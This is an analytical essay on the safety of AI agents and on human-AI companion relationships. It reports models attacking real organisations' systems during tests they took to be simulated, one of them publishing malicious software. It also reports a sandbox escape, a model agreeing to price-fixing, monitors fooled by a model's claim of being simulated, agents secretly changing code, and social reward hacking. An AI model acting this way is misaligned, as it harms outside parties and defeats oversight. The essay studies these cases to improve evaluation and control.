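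Seven months later, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team gave a less hopeful assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Lindsey judged that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is one researcher's assessment rather than an experiment, but it is compatible with the earlier results. Kutasov and colleagues found that some training carried over and some didn't, and they had to run experiments to learn which training did.

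Preference-based fine-tuning may still help an agent interpret a vague request. But the evidence is against relying on it to keep an agent within bounds in new settings, at least in the form developers used for chatbots. A fair test of the newer methods would use scenarios that outsiders wrote and the developer has never seen.

Gabriel and colleagues also hoped that interpretability would expose deception as it happened. Lindsey reports that the team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work, towards research that could improve safety within about 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning reveals less. This makes interpretability tools more necessary, but they aren't yet reliable. There is now some evidence for the article's warning that agents might deceive the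 programmers working with them. Anthropic has described simulations in which agents secretly changed code.

### When a sandbox leaks

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests that its staff believed were isolated. It had found three such incidents in a review of 141,006 test runs, and it later found a fourth. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises in which a model has to obtain a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up, which an outside partner had built, left them connected. As is normal in such tests, the models also ran without the safeguards against hacking that released versions have.

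Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. An internal research model mistook the internet for a replica and stopped once it worked out that the systems were real, but in most reruns it carried on. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

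Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation, but it changed its mind in September. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and that they had pursued the task recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the exercise, which makes the incidents a serious real-world version of the article's boat race example.

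They also suggest that better training has not solved the problem. Anthropic had applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to its production models from Opus 4.5 onwards, including Opus 4.7.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now wants testers to verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation and to monitor runs as they happen. In their prompts, testers should tell a model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that there is none. They should also check that an exercise can be solved, because agents given an impossible task often look for a way around it.

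Anthropic believes that correct configuration would have prevented these four incidents, but correct configuration isn't always enough. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a properly sealed sandbox through an unknown flaw. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

The article recommends both sandboxes and realistic tests, and the two conflict. In Anthropic's simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did so only after generating text that correctly described their surroundings as simulated. Anthropic therefore can't confidently predict what they would do on the real internet, and it can't safely test them there.

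Using sandboxes is still good advice, since the exercises revealed behaviour that Anthropic's other pre-release checks had missed. The four incidents are weak evidence for Mitchell and colleagues' case against fully autonomous agents, because the prompts set no limits on where the models could search and the intended isolation was missing. The escape from OpenAI's sealed sandbox is better evidence, because the models got past a real limit.

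### Letting outsiders in

An independent check matters because Anthropic built the models, investigated them and published the findings itself. It has agreed to let METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigate all four incidents. The first agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. The arrangement helped even before the investigation had properly begun, because staff assembling material for METR found the fourth incident in transcripts that the first search had missed.

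In October 2026, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff broader access, much like that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI took a somewhat different course in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

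This goes further than the trusted-tester programmes in the article, which didn't say whether testers could publish their findings. But the comparison with banks is generous, because these evaluators depend on agreements with the companies they examine and lack a bank examiner's legal powers. The arrangements will have been shown to work if an evaluator keeps its access after publishing something that seriously embarrasses the company.

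### Agents dealing with other agents

Each of the four Claude incidents involved a single agent. The article's third step concerns what happens when many agents interact, and testing each one separately may not reveal much about that.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the ways such systems can fail by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, the agents share a goal but can't fit their actions together, like two people who keep stepping the same way in a corridor. In conflict, the agents have different goals, and pursuing them leaves every agent worse off. In collusion, the agents cooperate successfully, but at someone else's expense. For example, pricing agents for rival phone networks might learn not to undercut one another, so every customer would pay more.

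Researchers have begun to study such interactions in simulated markets. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) describe experiments at Microsoft in which 100 agents acting for customers dealt with 300 agents acting for businesses. The customers' agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, compared offers and paid. The best models came close to the ideal outcome for customers, but only when the search tool gave them ideal results, and they did much worse as the market grew. Every model also tended to accept the first offer it received, which made replying quickly 10 to 30 times as advantageous as making a better offer.

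If real shopping agents behaved like this, businesses would gain more by answering quickly than by lowering their prices. A user might never notice, because the purchase would still be acceptable. The experiment used invented customers and 2025 models, so the size of the effect may well have changed. Still, the result supports the article's claim that markets of agents need separate attention.

Evidence on collusion is thinner. Anthropic mentions that Claude Fable 5 found reasons to join price-fixing during a business evaluation, after earlier calling the practice unethical. One test case can't show how often agents would collude in real markets. Records of the prices agents set in actual trade would be much better evidence. In June 2026 Google DeepMind, where two of the article's authors worked, announced funding for research on multi-agent safety.

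The article also suggested "regulatory agents" that would monitor other agents. Anthropic tested something similar when it ran its monitors on the first three incidents it disclosed. New monitors that read models' written reasoning caught two of them but missed the Mythos 5 case, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. Another monitor, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour. A regulatory agent probably shouldn't trust the claims of the agent it monitors without checking them.

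### Standards, incident reports and certificates

Technical standards have advanced furthest. By the end of 2025, 20 of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index supported the Model Context Protocol, a shared way to connect agents to tools and data. Only six, all products for businesses, supported Agent2Agent, a protocol Google introduced to let agents interact with one another.

These protocols let agents communicate, but they don't ensure that anyone can tell an agent from a person. Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the agents had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Six identified themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that a website could verify where they came from.

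Incident reporting is patchier. Eighteen of the agents had a scheme for outsiders to report security flaws, and Anthropic now plans to report regularly on its models' misbehaviour. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. But the law defines these incidents mainly in terms of death, injury, catastrophic risk and models that deceive their own developers. By Anthropic's account, the Claude break-ins involved none of these, so the law may not have required a report. The public knows about the break-ins largely because Anthropic chose to look for them and publish what it found.

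Certification of agents before release, which the article called crucial, has made the least progress. Most of the companies in the Index hold certificates for information security or for how they manage their systems, and five of the agents had no documented compliance standard. Under such schemes, an auditor can confirm that a company stores customers' data properly but never test whether its agent will spend a customer's money without permission.

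## Do relationships with AI agents serve their users?

An agent might stay within its permissions and still be bad for someone who relies on it every day. The *Nature* article discusses this possibility in its section on "social agents", which predicts that people will become more attached to AI systems as those systems begin to act for them.

People respond socially to machines with little prompting. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) retell a story about ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s. Its creator's secretary knew it was a program, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Drawing on older research, Kirk and colleagues say that to get this response, a machine must give social cues, such as greetings or jokes, and must seem to be the source of a message rather than a channel for someone else's.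 A mobile phone is only a channel, even for people who use it for hours a day. A chatbot meets both conditions, and developers can strengthen the effect by giving it a name, a human-like voice or terms of endearment.

Close relationships usually have a shared history, each party's behaviour affects the other, and neither party is easy to replace. A chatbot that remembers months of conversation offers much more of this than one that starts afresh each time. Users also come to depend in practical ways on an agent that books their appointments and pays their bills. *The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a visually impaired person who turns down a navigation programme because an AI assistant already does the job. Losing the assistant would be a problem for that person even if they felt no fondness for it.

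### Four standards

The *Nature* article takes its standards for relationships with AI agents from Manzini and colleagues, including Keeling and Gabriel. They drew these standards (benefit, autonomy, care and flourishing) from what several ethical traditions say about relationships between people. Benefit concerns fairly direct effects on the user, while flourishing concerns whether the user can grow into the kind of person they want to be. Autonomy means acting on one's own motives, without manipulation or coercion. Care means a commitment to meet the user's needs, and it falls mainly on the developer because an assistant can simulate concern but, they assume, can't feel it.

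The examples in this table are illustrations, some of them adapted from the paper.

| Standard | An assistant meets it when it... | An assistant breaches it when it... |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | includes the safety warnings when it explains a repair | agrees with a user who asks whether to self-harm |
| Autonomy | lets the user decide how often it starts a conversation | says it was lonely, to stop the user logging off |
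| Care | warns a blind user well before a navigation feature ends, and helps find another | encourages the user to rely on a feature its developer is about to withdraw |
| Flourishing | helps a user rehearse a hard conversation with a sister, then suggests ringing her | takes the user's side in every quarrel |

Manzini and colleagues intend these as minimum requirements. A relationship that meets them is "appropriate" only in the sense that it is not inappropriate, and people may still disagree about whether it is worth having. The researchers also acknowledge that they drew on Western traditions and that people from other cultures might produce a different list.

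### Preferences that the system helps to shape

Kirk and colleagues explain why giving users what they want can fail to serve them. Training a model on people's preferences assumes that those preferences are stable and form independently of the system. In a long relationship, the system influences what the user wants and how they judge what they get.

Suppose someone who has just moved to a new city tells an assistant in January that they want to make friends. They enjoy talking to it in the evenings, and by June they would rather do that than go out. They rate the conversations more highly than ever, and each one gave them what they wanted at the time. But they have lost their aim of making friends without ever deciding to give it up.

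Kirk and colleagues call the general pattern "social reward hacking", when a system uses social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that earn short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, but harm the user's long-term well-being. It resembles the boat that circled the lagoon for points, except that here the system also influences the person whose responses determine its score. No one has to intend this. Models can learn to flatter users, for instance, just because developers train them to win approval.

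Good relationships change people too. If the assistant had talked its user into taking up running, it would also have shaped a preference. Kirk and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell legitimate change from undue influence. They suggest helping users notice patterns they would not endorse on reflection, and judging relationships by whether they support three basic psychological needs: competence, autonomy and connection with others. This is a reasonable guide, but using it requires measuring how users fare over months rather than how they rate a reply.

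### What the trials found

Researchers have begun to do this over periods of weeks. In the largest trial discussed here, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 adults for four weeks. They asked participants to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). According to OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), participants received $100 for completing the study, and the researchers registered their questions in advance.

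The conditions made little difference. After allowing for time spent, people who used the neutral or engaging voice ended slightly less lonely than those who typed (regression coefficients of −0.04 and −0.03, respectively) and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot (−0.07 and −0.11). By comparison, the coefficient for initial loneliness was 0.88. Personal conversations left people a little lonelier than a free choice of topic did (0.03), but less dependent (−0.06).

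Heavier daily use was associated with more loneliness (0.03), less contact with other people (−0.05), more emotional dependence (0.10) and more compulsive use (0.04). This result is the closest to the concern in the article, but the trial did not randomize how long people talked. The analysis adjusts for how lonely they were at the start, but someone who had a bad month might well have turned to the chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, and Fang and colleagues accept that the season could explain both changes.

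In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or, as a control, to play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. They found no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships, but participants who saw the chatbot as more human-like reported that it had affected their social lives more.

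How much an AI companion helps its user seems to depend heavily on what the user would otherwise be doing. A companion may be better than nothing but worse than contact with another person. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an experiment in which texting an AI companion every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly assigned human peer, though the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. The same review cites a six-week study of college students in which a wellness companion improved well-being relative to students who didn't get the app.

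All of this is weak evidence about agents that act. The participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial talked to a chatbot for about five minutes a day on average, and it did not carry out tasks for them. Most had never used a companion chatbot, so few can have had the long shared history that the article describes. Conversation time would also be a poor measure of dependence on an agent, because it could manage someone's money and appointments while they hardly spoke to it. To test for that kind of dependence, a trial would need to give people a working assistant for many months, then take it away and see how they coped.

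### When the company changes the companion

Companies have already run something like the second half of that experiment, without the controls. In February 2023 Luka, which makes Replika, released an update that blocked erotic role play and changed the underlying language model. Users found that companions they had known for months or years had become "cold" or "distant", and one said that a partner had been lobotomised. There were reasons to tighten the product. Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka that same month to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the company had no age checks.

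The *Nature* article uses Ted Chiang's story *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), in which people raise childlike AI agents and the company that made them stops supporting them, to show what can happen when a developer's aims differ from the user's. Alongside a duty of care, Gabriel and his co-authors ask developers to say clearly how long a system will last, to be open about terms of service and to let users take their data with them. In the story, having the data is not enough. The owners have copies of their agents, but the virtual world the agents live in falls out of use, and the owners can't afford to move them to a newer one.

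A close parallel occurred as the article appeared, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 without giving users time to prepare. Users protested under #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the protest. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 per cent described relying on it for work or other tasks. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence of how most users felt.

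GPT-4o's reprieve lasted six months. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated could mean about 100,000 people.

The two withdrawals allow a rough test of the article's proposals. Notice would probably have helped in August, when one user who relied on GPT-4o for creative work called its removal "without prior notice" a huge blow to business. In February users had about two weeks' notice, and the protest was larger. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) tracked 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that they peaked around the final retirement. This doesn't show that notice is useless, since two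 weeks is short and the protesters had by then had months to organise. But many of them wanted something other than notice. Among posts that made a specific demand, 46 per cent called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42 per cent called for the model to be kept or restored, and only 12 per cent called for a fairer transition. These figures are provisional, since Wu used a small OpenAI model to sort the posts and has not finished checking the results.

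Data portability would have helped even less. A user can export years of conversations, but the export doesn't include the model that produced the replies. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one user wrote of a companion. Lai suggests this is why so few people talked about moving to another service. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says the model remained available to software developers, and some users tried to rebuild their companions that way. According to Wu, however, the newest fixed version available dated from November 2024, and a few days after the retirement OpenAI withdrew the later version that ChatGPT had used.

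Clear terms of service are the weakest of the three remedies. In *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, Lange (2026) compares an AI companion company to a financial adviser who spends months winning a client's trust and then points to a disclaimer in the contract. The disclaimer doesn't cancel the obligation that the adviser's conduct created. Lange would add independent review of updates that affect established relationships, and a period in which users could opt out of those updates.

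Only continued access to GPT-4o would have given the protesters what they most wanted from it, but there was a case against keeping it available. OpenAI had rolled back one update in April 2025 because the update made the model too flattering, and the company presented GPT-5 as less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. If that was right, the duty of care gave OpenAI reason both to provide the continuity that attached users needed and to stop offering a product that made people dependent. The *Nature* article doesn't say which should take priority. A company could partly meet both aims by closing such a model to new users at once and letting existing users keep it for a year instead of a fortnight.

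### Who decides what is good for the user?

One objection to worries about unhealthy reliance is that adults who want an agreeable companion are entitled to one, and that a technology company is poorly placed to judge what makes a life go well. Users of GPT-4o argued much the same, and one likened OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" who takes a child's plate away. Their case grew stronger in September 2025, when OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen.

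Manzini and colleagues anticipate the objection. They don't think everyone should have to use an assistant for self-improvement, and they note that some people choose an AI companion because it isn't human. They draw on shared decision-making in medicine, where the doctor contributes expertise and the patient explains their values and circumstances. Users would decide whether the assistant should challenge them and how personal the conversations become. In the *Nature* article, Gabriel and colleagues likewise want users to keep meaningful control over the depth and intensity of the relationship.

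User control answers much of the complaint, but not the problem Kirk and colleagues raise, which is that users' preferences can change as they use an agent. Someone who wanted friends in January may want something different when they change the settings in June. One partial solution would be to let users set limits in advance and make them wait a day before loosening them, as some gambling sites do with deposit limits. This would keep users in control while preventing them from loosening limits on impulse.

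Two of the *Nature* authors, Keeling and Manzini, have since moved in a less permissive direction. In *We Need Accountability in Human-AI Agent Relationships* (October 2025), written with Benjamin Lange and Amanda McCroskery, they argue that an agent's engagement should depend on how its user behaves, much as a friend might pull back from someone who was rude to a waiter. They say an agent can distance itself, for example by taking a more neutral tone with an abusive user. It can also refuse a request, such as one for help cheating in an exam, or discourage the user from a harmful plan. It should normally start with the milder measures and become firmer when the behaviour is serious or persistent.

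Distancing makes sense for threats and abuse, where other people may suffer. It is less convincing for attachment, which the paper also lists as a reason for it. A lonely user whose companion suddenly turned neutral would have much the same experience as Replika's users in 2023, although the paper recommends gentle transitions and brief explanations. It offers no evidence that the method works and leaves open how to balance it against autonomy. Accountability is also one-sided because, as Lange points out in a later paper, the user has nobody within the relationship to hold to account when a company rewrites a companion's personality.

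### What the law requires

Legislators have concentrated on the most serious harms. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025 and in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Operators must tell users they are dealing with an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a published procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring users at risk to crisis services. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must take steps to prevent sexually explicit material. By default, it must also remind the minor at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A similar New York law, in force since November 2025, requires regular reminders for adults too.

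Of the four standards, these laws do most for benefit, through their rules on suicide. They protect autonomy to a degree, since users need to know what they are talking to in order to make an informed choice, but SB 243 doesn't stop a chatbot from pleading with an adult to stay. Its reminders to take a break are about the closest it comes to supporting flourishing. It also exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, whereas Manzini and colleagues worry that people will grow attached to assistants built for purposes other than companionship. The laws fall further short on care, because neither state's companion law requires a company to warn users before it changes or withdraws a companion. Neither would have required OpenAI to give even the two weeks' notice it gave in 2026.
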